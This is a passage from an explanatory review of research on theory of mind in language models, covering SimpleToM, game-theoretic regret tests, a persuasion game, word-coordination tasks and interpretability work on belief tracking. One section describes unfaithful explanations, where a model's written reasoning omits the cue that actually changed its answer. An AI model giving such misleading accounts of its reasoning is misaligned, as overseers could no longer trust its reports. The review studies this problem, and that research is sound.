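In one check, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate, from GPT-4o's action predictions, how likely each mental state should be after an action, and compared this with GPT-4o's answers. For example, if GPT-4o predicts that Jason would probably cross the room if he dislikes oranges and probably not otherwise, it should rate a dislike of oranges as more likely given that he crossed the room. The other check was more lenient. The researchers put a mental state that GPT-4o had inferred from an action back into the question and looked at whether GPT-4o now predicted that action, regardless of whether a person would have made the same inference.

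GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its action predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences, but imperfect agreement does not show that they are unrelated.

Perfect agreement may also have been impossible on the generous check. Suppose Jason likes both fruits, believes that both containers hold both, and walks to the basket. HumanToM would never predict this action, but GPT-4o had to infer the beliefs or desires behind actions like it. By HumanToM's rules, no desire explains the action in 45 of the 162 questions about desires, and no belief explains it in 9 of the 54 questions about beliefs. If all of these questions counted, a reasoner that followed HumanToM perfectly would have scored at most 72% on desires and 83% on beliefs. Questions about both are fairer because some combination of beliefs and desires can explain either action.

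All of these results come from one model, a May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in November 2024. They expect other language models to do similarly but leave the question open. Results for the same release on another test show how it compares with later models.

### Mary and the mouldy Pringles

A can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable?

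*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has three questions like these for each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers all approved. Soubki and Rambow's small models had solved SimpleToM after training on it, but Gu and colleagues tested models without that training. They later added newer models, up to GPT-5. Random guessing would score 50% on every question.

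| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5-preview (February 2025) | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

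In at least 34% of the stories, GPT-5 correctly answered that the character didn't know about the problem, then predicted that the character would act as if they did. It also predicted behaviour less accurately than o1-preview, which was almost a year older. All the later models in the table did better than GPT-4o on behaviour, so the results from ContainerWorld and MovieWorld may not hold for them. But they were all still less accurate at predicting what the character would do than at judging whether the character knew about the problem.

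Gu and colleagues also collected human answers for 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less than the models' from one question to the next, so the models' drop was not just the one people show.

The scores for judging behaviour are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, which means it nearly always called the behaviour unreasonable. It may have forgotten that Mary didn't know about the mould, or it may have thought that buying mouldy crisps is a bad choice whatever she knew. In one written answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called a character's behaviour unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue". This looks more like a different standard of reasonableness than a failure to notice that the character didn't know. The researchers tried other wordings, such as whether it was *wrong* of Mary to pay, and the three models they tested still scored no more than 30%. But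 these wordings also asked the models to judge the action, so they could still have judged it by its outcome.

Predicting behaviour is a better test, because Mary can't report mould that she doesn't know about, whatever one thinks of her purchase. But the character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, a weakness it shares with the faux pas test. The scores of 95% and above may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "not aware", which would make the gap look larger than it is. Gu and colleagues defend using only unaware characters with the usual argument for false-belief tasks, but that argument for including false beliefs doesn't justify leaving out true ones.

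### What a reminder changes

In a further experiment, the researchers gave three models different kinds of help. One was a reminder, which added the question about the character's knowledge and the model's own answer to the prompt. They also asked for step-by-step reasoning, with and without an instruction to think about what each person is aware of. The table shows two of the models' accuracy on behaviour, followed by their accuracy on judgement.

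| Help | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5%, 15.3% | 67.0%, 24.9% |
| Reason step by step | 62.8%, 39.2% | 77.2%, 39.4% |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8%, 42.2% | 96.9%, 84.1% |
| Reason about what each person is aware of | 87.4%, 86.7% | 92.7%, 77.8% |
| Reminder and reasoning about awareness | 93.5%, 94.7% | 96.9%, 96.5% |

The reminder only repeated what the model had already answered, yet it raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting behaviour by 33 points. GPT-4o could apparently predict what an unaware person would do once the prompt mentioned that they were unaware, but it had trouble considering this without help. Similarly, GPT-4 did better on the ice cream stories once the text said that Anna had recognised the contents.

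More reasoning is not enough if it leaves out the character's point of view. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour who does not know about the snake sees her carrying it towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When asked to reason step by step, it listed the snake, stated that the neighbour would be concerned about safety, and reached the same wrong answer. It took the neighbour's ignorance into account only when the instructions mentioned awareness.

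Gu and colleagues regard such help as a fragile patch and conclude that the models lack the ability to apply theory of mind reliably on their own. One could also say that the models have the ability but often fail to use it. The difference hardly matters to someone relying on an AI assistant, since nobody will remind it what Mary knows, but it affects how to interpret the low scores. If a model predicts correctly when reminded what a character doesn't know, a wrong answer without the reminder doesn't show that it lacks any understanding of how knowledge affects behaviour.

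The reminder may also work only as a cue, as "recognises" might have in the ice cream stories, because "not aware" always points to the same kind of answer. Adding a character who knows about the snake would test this. The researchers did not give the reminder to the models that reason by default, such as GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of their gap it would close.

### Predicting a partner and playing against one

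In SimpleToM, the model has to predict someone else's action, while in conversation or a game it also has to choose its own. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, call the ability to predict others *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt to them *functional theory of mind*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap".

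They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much less a player earns than it would by responding perfectly to its partner:

regret per round = (reward from the best response − reward actually received), averaged over all rounds

In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the program always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which earns 1 point per round. Random play wins about as often as it loses, so it averages about 0 points per round and has a regret of about 1.

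The researchers also asked each model to predict the program's next move, and calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions. For comparison, they included a simple learning program that counts its partner's past moves and tracks which of its own moves work well.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
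| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played hardly better than at random. Random play is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but a poor one against a program that always plays rock.

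*Position* concludes that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". When people correctly predict what someone else will do, we assume they will use the prediction to decide what to do themselves. The paper's plain-language summary argues that benchmarks make the same assumption about models, which don't always reason consistently from one question to the next.

They are right that consistency needs testing. SimpleToM supports them, since GPT-5 often did not use its own answer about what a character knew. But people are not perfectly consistent either. Gu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly in which a director asks adults for objects. The adults often choose an object that the director can't see, although they can presumably work out what the director can see. So a model that sometimes fails to act on what it knows may still be like people, and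 the gap between what it knows and how it acts has to be compared with theirs.

The rock-paper-scissors results are also a strange basis for claims about theory of mind. After 50 rounds of rock, predicting another rock only requires continuing a list, which is what language models learn to do. The learning program predicts by counting, and its partner has no beliefs or desires to infer. So the models may be predicting correctly for the wrong reasons. If so, the gap between their predictions and their play is not a gap between understanding a partner and acting on that understanding. Riemer and colleagues would not object to the counting, because they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour and don't require an explicit model of anyone's mental states.

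A player can also do well at the game itself without considering its partner. For example, a player could repeat any move that wins and otherwise try a new one. Against a program that always plays rock, it might lose once with scissors and tie once with rock before finding paper. It then falls at most 3 points short of the best possible score, a regret of 0.03, which is lower than any in the table.

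A rule like this could explain a result that puzzled the researchers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had a regret of only 0.07 in the same game but predicted its partner's move correctly just 63.7% of the time. Its regret would have been 0.54 if it had acted on its predictions, so it may instead have kept playing what had worked.

Its results against a tit-for-tat partner, which bases its move on the model's last one, are consistent with this. Besides rock-paper-scissors, the researchers used the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. If the partner copies the model's last move, repeating a successful move keeps working in the Battle of the Sexes, where the model's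 regret was 0.05, compared with 0.47 for the learning program. In the other two games, repeating a successful move soon stops working, and the model's regret was much higher than the learning program's, at 0.91 against 0.22 in rock-paper-scissors and 4.79 against 0.25 in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### When the prediction is supplied

A player who knows what its partner will do can still fail to work out the best reply, just as someone can correctly predict a chess opponent's next move and not know how to answer it. On this view, a model may fail to act on a belief because of limits in planning, which is an auxiliary task demand, rather than a fault in its theory of mind.

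An experiment by Riemer and colleagues bears directly on this reply. They told Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move before it chose its own. In another version, they also urged it to maximise its reward. The partner always repeated one move. The table shows regret per round, which can be compared only within the same game because payoffs differ between games.

| Condition | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
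|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a move | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Told the partner's next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Told the move and urged to maximise reward | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Simple learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Even when the model was told its partner's move and no longer had to predict it, it did worse than the learning program. In the Battle of the Sexes, being told the move made almost no difference, so most of the regret in that game must have come from something other than predicting the partner, such as working with the payoffs or with a long record of previous rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model did much better when the prompt left out either the payoffs or the record than when the prompt included both.

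The researchers present this as further evidence that models don't respond rationally to what they know, and they acknowledge that reasoning over long contexts is central to the problem. But the result also supports the planning reply. If regret stays high even when a model has nothing left to understand about its partner, then high regret doesn't measure how badly the model understands that partner.

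In the prisoner's dilemma, regret also depends on the model's goal. The best response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect every time, so a model that favored cooperation would have high regret even if it understood its partner perfectly. The researchers included both competitive and cooperative games partly to rule out this explanation, which can't account for the failures in rock-paper-scissors.

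The planning reply is less convincing for SimpleToM, because choosing between paying for the crisps and reporting the mould takes very little planning, and a reminder of what Mary knew made a large difference. In rock-paper-scissors, supplying the prediction helped somewhat, but much of the regret remained. The two tests thus seem to expose different weaknesses, even though both look like a failure to use information the model has.

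### Asking before persuading

In the repeated games, the model can learn about its partner by reading the record, but in real conversation it may have to ask. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target is a program that chooses rationally according to its own preferences but is missing four facts about the proposals. The persuader has to reveal two of these facts and withhold the other two, because revealing all four would make the target choose a different proposal. In the *revealed* version, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. In the *hidden* version, the persuader has to ask the target, which answers honestly.

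| | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People (124 participants) | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 11 points lower than people |

The researchers set chance at a generous 10%, and o1-preview's hidden score was not reliably above it. People did reliably better than both chance and o1-preview.

Unlike Llama-3 in the repeated games, o1-preview acted well on what it was told about the other player, but it was worse at finding this out for itself. People asked about everything the other player knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while none of the models did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview gave away 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people.

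Moore and colleagues argue that asking the right questions requires a causal model of the other person, which the language models, unlike people, lack. But o1-preview did much better when the task made the option to ask more obvious. It won 60% of games when given an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking a question and revealing a fact on each turn. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the improvement is large. It suggests that o1-preview could use the answers but often didn't ask, perhaps because developers train chatbots to supply information more than to request it. A general hint that it could ask about preferences did not produce the same gain.

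Human participants asked about the target's mental states about as often in the revealed version, where the answers were already on the screen, as in the hidden version. Some of them may therefore have asked out of habit, without working out that they needed to. That habit is useful with real people, but it means that success in the hidden version is not clear evidence that they planned using a model of the target's mind. Players also had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, which probably explains why some participants never won.

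### Choosing the same word

A more recent game, from *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), needs much less memory and planning. Two copies of the same model have to choose the same word from a list without communicating. They need to find a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players so that each can expect the other to choose it.

One copy of the model plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and they choose from the words *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The right choice depends on what each copy knows.

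| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | The word relates to both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own job, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | The word doesn't depend on either job |

The list of words stays the same, so a model can't make all three expected choices by always picking the word that best fits its own job. Each player knows what the other has been told. This setup is a good test of whether a change in someone's knowledge changes what a model does.

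Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time, whether one or both players knew the other's job. When neither knew, it had trouble unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models were much smaller, and they generally made the expected choice only about 20% to 30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. Two players picking at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time.

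In many of the failed games, the models' written reasoning correctly tracked what both players knew. If that reasoning reflects how they chose, this resembles the gap in SimpleToM. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are evidence that at least one leading model of 2026 can adjust its own choice to another player's knowledge in an unfamiliar format, which makes it risky to generalise from GPT-4o's failures in 2024.

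But Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because it had also written the scenarios, so the expected answers depended partly on its own associations between words and jobs. It also labelled the models' reasoning, without a formal check against human labels. Each model played with a copy of itself, so two players could match because they had the same tendencies.

The expected word is not always the only sensible choice either. Two players could agree on *bicycle* in every version by picking whichever word comes first in the alphabet. They would win each time, but the researchers would count it as a success only when neither player knew the other's job. The study used only ten scenarios and no human players, so we don't know how often people would choose the expected words. Pairing different models with each other and with people, using words that none of them had written, would show how much of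 Gemini's success depended on being paired with itself.

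## What written reasoning and internal activity show about the route to an answer

A model that correctly predicts where Sally will look can usually explain that she was out of the room when Anne moved the chocolate, so she still thinks it is in the basket. This explanation may not describe how the model got its answer. A model trained on many discussions of Sally and Anne has also been trained on many explanations like this one, so it could reach "basket" by a shortcut and then write the explanation that usually goes with that answer. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the model reasoned about Sally's belief just by reading its explanation.

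An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and a bad explanation doesn't prove that the process behind the answer was flawed. The small model that denied anyone had moved Ava's pumpkin still answered correctly, so something other than its stated reason may have produced the answer.

### Planting a cue

Experimenters can test faithfulness by adding a cue that should make no difference and checking whether the model mentions it. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about Sally-Anne stories twice. The second time, each prompt includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is the box. Thirty answers change from basket to box, but the written reasoning mentions the professor in only 10 of those cases. In the other 20, it gives a reason about Sally.

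Some of the 30 answers might have changed anyway, because models often answer differently when someone repeats a question. The experimenter should also repeat the questions without the remark. If five answers change from basket to box on a plain repeat, the remark probably caused about 25 of the 30 changes. The model's output then included an acknowledgment of the remark's influence in at most ten of about 25 cases, or 40%.

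*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) as evidence that a model's explanation can differ from the computation behind its answer. Researchers in this area change the prompt and look for answers that don't fit the stated reasons.

For theory of mind, the interesting cues are those already in the stories, such as the word "thinks", which made models more likely to name the place where David had left his wine. If a model explained its answer only by what David saw, it would leave out the verb's influence. The explanation could still be partly right, since David's knowledge and the wording may both have contributed to the answer. People show the same effect, and few would think to mention the verb when explaining their answers.

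Another test is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the reasoning includes the sentence "Sally did not see the move", an experimenter can change it to "Sally saw the move" and check whether the answer switches to the box. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that sentence. If it switches, the model can use the written reasoning, but it may still have had an answer before it wrote anything.

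### Information that a model has but does not use

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. These numbers are the internal activity, and anyone can record and change them in an open-weight model.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a model's internal activity, such as whether Sam believes her bag holds popcorn or chocolate. If the probe predicts well on new stories, the activity contains information about that fact. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues used simple probes to read characters' beliefs from a model's activity.

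But the model may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose a model's activity consists of only two numbers when it answers a question about Sam. The first is positive if the story mentions a transparent bag and negative if it mentions an opaque one. The second is positive if the label reads "chocolate". In both stories below, the bag holds popcorn.

| Bag | First number | Second number | Sam believes | Model answers |
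|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, labelled "chocolate" | −1 | +1 | chocolate | chocolate |
| Transparent, labelled "chocolate" | +1 | +1 | popcorn | chocolate |

A probe could read Sam's belief perfectly from the first number, but the model's answers depend only on the second, so it gets the transparent bag wrong. Changing the second number would switch its answers to popcorn, but changing the first would not affect them.

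Changing a model's internal activity is called a *causal intervention*. In the most common kind, researchers run the model on two stories, copy part of the activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. They often copy only a small component, which they find by training a program to search for the one that changes the answer most reliably.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity also need a control, because disturbing a network almost anywhere can change its answer. In one of Steele and colleagues' tests on a small Qwen model, copying a random component produced the intended answer in 58% of cases. Copying a trained component of the same size produced it in 88%, and copying a slightly larger trained component produced it in every case. Without the random control, someone might have credited the trained component with the whole effect.

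### The colour reported and the colour used

Steele and colleagues also used interventions to test whether a model reasons with the same value it reports. The model read about a coloured object and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. It then named either the object's colour or the person who should get it. The researchers trained one component to change the colour answer and another to change the person answer.

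| Model | Component trained to change | Colour answers changed | Person answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | the person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | the colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | the person | 29% | 100% |

The researchers could change the colour Qwen reported without changing where it sent the object. They see this as a physical basis for unfaithful explanations, because one part of the network can control what a model reports while another controls what it infers.

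That goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The models gave one-word answers without written reasoning, and the mismatch appeared only because the researchers created it. Timing may also matter. The researchers usually intervened at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, when the model may already have worked out both the colour and the person. In Falcon3 they usually intervened at layer 13 of 22, and there changing the colour also changed the person about half the time. This would be expected if the model had not yet finished applying the rule, though the two models differ in other ways too. The experiment shows that reports and inferences can disagree inside a network, but it doesn't show how often they do when a model explains an answer about Sally.

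### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash and colleagues tried to trace the whole route from a story to an answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer". When asked what he believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model got 95% of these questions right when the stories didn't say who could see whom, and 92% when they did.

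The researchers proposed that the model answers in four steps:

1. It marks Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second. The marks, called ordering IDs, record position and don't depend on the words themselves.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle, together with the mark for the first drink.
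3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model brings copies of their marks to the end of the prompt. It then looks back for a drink stored with the same two marks and retrieves that drink's mark.
4. It looks back once more, for the drink with that mark, and retrieves the word "beer".

They call each of the last two steps a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant puts one copy of a number on the coat, gives the other to the owner, and matches them when the owner returns. This arrangement would suit a model that processes the story before the question, because only the question determines which drink is needed.

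### Getting the answer "beer" when both stories say otherwise

The most convincing intervention tested whether the model retrieves a mark before a word. In the original story, the question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is coffee. In a second version, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is tea. The researchers copied the model's activity at the very end of the prompt from the second version into the original.

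If that activity contained the word "tea", the original run should now produce "tea". If it contained only the mark for the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the *original* story and answer "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both versions, so a model that carried the answer forward would be unlikely to produce it.

Both results occurred at different depths. The model consistently answered beer when the researchers copied activity from layers 34 to 52, but answered tea in all 80 pairs of stories when they copied it from after layer 56. The mark therefore seems to come before the word, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

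They tested the earlier steps in a similar way. The table gives the layers where the results fitted the prediction.

| What the researchers changed | Predicted answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The marks stored with the two drinks, by swapping them | The other drink | Best fit at 33–38 |
| The marks on the characters and containers, holding the drinks' activity fixed | The other drink | 20–34 |
| The activity at the end of the prompt, before the word arrives | The drink in the other position | 34–52 |
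| The activity at the end of the prompt, after the word arrives | The drink from the other version | After 56 |

In the control for the second row, the researchers changed the marks on the characters and containers without holding the drinks' activity fixed, and the intervention no longer reliably changed the answer. In the cloakroom, this is like changing the number on both the coat and the owner's ticket. They still match, so the owner gets the same coat.

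For stories in which one character can observe the other, the researchers proposed a third lookback. They copied activity from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't. Copying it only at the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Copying it only at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Copying it in both places worked from layer 10 onwards, including the layers in between, where neither change was enough alone. This is good evidence that the model connects the two places somewhere in those middle layers. The researchers think it retrieves the mark for the character Bob observed, but they say that stories with only two characters can't settle this.

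### What the restaurant stories leave out

The model had answered all 80 pairs correctly, so the experiments explain only its correct answers. The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which also did well. Many other models did not do well, especially when the story specified who could see whom.

| Model | Accuracy without visibility sentences | Accuracy with them |
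|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

Size alone doesn't explain these results, since Gemma-3-27B did much worse than a Qwen model about half as large. With a third character added, the three models the researchers had examined still did well when nobody could observe anyone, but none was consistently right once visibility mattered.

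A bigger limitation is that nobody in the restaurant stories has a false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The instructions also state that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so the model didn't have to infer the link between seeing and knowing, which is where GPT-4 seemed to go wrong with Anna's ice cream.

Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, and found similar steps in similar layers. But the components of the activity that held the marks differed significantly from those in the restaurant stories. The model may therefore use the same kind of procedure for both sets without tracking beliefs in a single place. The researchers consider the BigToM evidence preliminary.

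### Blue to Anna, red in reality

To track a false belief, a model must keep what someone believes separate from what is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) looked for where this happens. The models it tested read that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red, then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

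The researchers propose two components. The *value slot* stores a colour, and the *router* selects whether the model reads out the believed colour or the real one when the question arrives.

To test the value slot, they trained a component to change the answer about Anna's belief and then used it on the question about reality. There it had 95% of its usual effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. The slot therefore seems to hold the colour without specifying whether that colour is what Anna believes or what is real.

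By contrast, a probe applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activity at the colour word classified the colour as Anna's belief or the reality with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. The component that controlled the colour did not use this information to separate belief from reality, though another part of the network might. This is a real case of the problem with Sam's two numbers, since anyone relying on the probe might have concluded that the separation happened at that word.

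To test the router, the researchers copied a component from a different context, such as one in which somebody believes that a bowl is green. The model should answer green if the component carried a colour, but blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, if it only selected the believed version. The model answered blue every time. When the component came from a statement about reality, the model gave the cup's real colour. As in the "beer" experiment, this distinguishes a component that holds the answer from one that determines where to find it.

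The two routers also seem to be separate. Using the belief router to switch an answer to reality, or the reality router to switch an answer to belief, had at most 28% of the usual effect, just under the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2.

An intervention can reveal a route that a network could use but normally doesn't, so the researchers also removed the routers during ordinary runs, without copying anything in.

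| Model | Belief questions correct | Reality questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, before removal | 95.6% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B, after removal | 0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before removal | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after removal | 0% | 2% |

Removing a random component of the same size made little difference. This is the best evidence that these models normally depend on the routers, although Qwen was not very accurate to begin with.

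### When the text does not state the belief

So far, the text has stated outright what Anna believes. A model could pass the test by repeating the colour in the clause with "believes", and it may use the router to do this. That would be similar to repeating the label on Sam's bag.

The researchers therefore also used stories in which the model has to work out a character's belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben, and the model is asked what colour Carol thinks the cup is. When the researchers switched which painter Carol had seen, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what made no difference to Qwen's answers.

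The models seem to store stated beliefs and beliefs they have to work out in the same place. In Qwen2.5-14B, a component trained on stated beliefs had 74% of its usual effect on worked-out beliefs, and one trained on worked-out beliefs had 79% of its usual effect on stated ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 47% and 89%, so the overlap is less complete in that model.

The second kind of story is better evidence of belief tracking, but it still makes the task easier by stating whom Carol saw. A model could use the rule "give the colour painted by the person she saw". Unlike repeating the last colour, this rule depends on what Carol knows, but it would not help a model realise that she can see through a transparent bag, or that she would have noticed Ben because he was standing next to her.

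### Small models and other failures

All three models with about 3 billion parameters had trouble with Carol's belief, while three models with about 7 billion, each from a different family, answered correctly regardless of the order of events. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw had acted first or last. It apparently relied partly on whichever colour came last.

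This does not mean that an ability appears at 7 billion parameters. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B reached 87% on the same task regardless of the order of the sentences. Its earlier trouble was therefore partly a failure to show what it could do, much like the effects of task demands that Hu and Frank found in small models. When Anna's belief conflicted with reality, however, the examples taught the model a strategy that depended on sentence order, and its answers about belief got worse.

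The researchers found a similar difference for beliefs about beliefs. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it tended to give the cup's real colour. The version trained to follow instructions was right 94% of the time. But the original version reached 99% or more when the prompt took it through Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it. As with the reminder about the mouldy Pringles, the model could answer correctly once the prompt pointed it to the right consideration.

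Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 88% right on questions like this about the cup, but only 57% to 65% when the story was about a moved object. For those stories, it had switched to guessing based on the order in which the two places were mentioned. Finding a belief-tracking mechanism in its answers about cups therefore does not establish that it uses the same mechanism for moved objects.

Copying the belief router into a question that already asked about a belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers. The researchers suspect that the copied activity was slightly unlike anything that normally occurs at that point in those models. The check was uninformative for Mistral, which kept its original answer 67% of the time, hardly more than the 63% for a random component. The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are more trustworthy than those for the 7-billion-parameter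 ones, because it met the researchers' accuracy requirements on all five samples of stories, while the smaller models met them on only one.

### A mechanism that also works for paintings

These experiments rule out some simple explanations that checking answers against a key could not. If a model always repeated the last drink, or named a drink without regard to who the question was about, it would have no internal marks for Bob and the bottle that could change its answer to beer. On the restaurant stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct used the relation between a character, a container and a drink.

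In a sense, the model still looks things up, but it builds the entries from the story it has just read instead of using a ready-made table like the multiplication program's. The procedure therefore works for new combinations of names and drinks. People may well do something similar when they remember who put what where.

The experiments don't establish that the entries have anything to do with minds. A model could use the same lookbacks to answer which drink Bob *poured* into the bottle. Steele and colleagues' study of mental spaces gives this worry some support. They trained components on sentences about beliefs, paintings, the past and imagined situations, for example that a flower is white in a painting but red in reality. They used a component trained on one kind of sentence to control answers about the others. The average scores were 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in three small models, where 0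 means the component worked no better than a random one and 1 means it worked as well as on the kind of sentence it was trained on.

So these models seem to distinguish Anna's belief from reality in much the same way as they distinguish a painting from reality. An outdated picture and an outdated belief may be largely the same problem for the models, at least when the text states what the belief is, though they are evidently different problems for the older autistic children who pass the false-photograph task but fail false-belief tasks.

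It is debatable whether that counts against theory of mind. People might also use a general system for representing situations that aren't real, along with some further ability to work out what others have seen and want. The shared component would then be a legitimate part of theory of mind. A sharper test would remove that component and check whether the model can no longer answer questions about beliefs but can still answer those about paintings. The results so far suggest that it would get much worse at both.

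Researchers could also use these methods to learn more about the altered stories that models got wrong. With an open-weight model, they could record the model's internal activity on the story that says Anna recognises what is in her transparent container, then copy it into the model's run on the version that leaves this out, sentence by sentence and layer by layer. If the answer changed only when they copied the activity at the word "recognises", the model had probably never inferred from the shorter version that Anna knew. If copying the activity at the question was enough to change the answer, the model may have made the inference but failed to use it.

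### What to look for inside a model

Whether a mechanism counts as theory of mind depends on how theory of mind is defined. Hu and colleagues warn that research into mechanisms is "not a cure-all", because researchers have to choose which features of a network are relevant, and their choice depends on what they think theory of mind is. Someone who defines it as keeping track of who knows what could accept the lookbacks as part of it, but someone who defines it as explaining actions by beliefs and desires would point out that nobody in the restaurant stories wants anything, and that the model never has to predict or explain what the characters do.

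Starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it carries a further danger. Steele and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues, who showed that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may relate activity to the algorithm in any way they like. Both research groups tried to avoid this by using simple components and making predictions that could easily have failed. "Beer" was a good prediction because few other accounts of the model would have produced it.

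Hu and colleagues suggest using *inverse planning* as a standard of comparison. Planning goes from a person's beliefs and desires to an action. Inverse planning starts with the action and works back to the beliefs and desires that would best explain it, usually by Bayes' rule:

*P*(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ *P*(action | beliefs, desires) × *P*(beliefs, desires)

For example, Mia believes that the near stall sells tea and the far stall sells coffee. She walks to the far stall. Suppose she would do this 90% of the time if she wanted coffee and 5% of the time if she wanted tea, and that both desires were equally likely beforehand. The probability that she wants coffee is then 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

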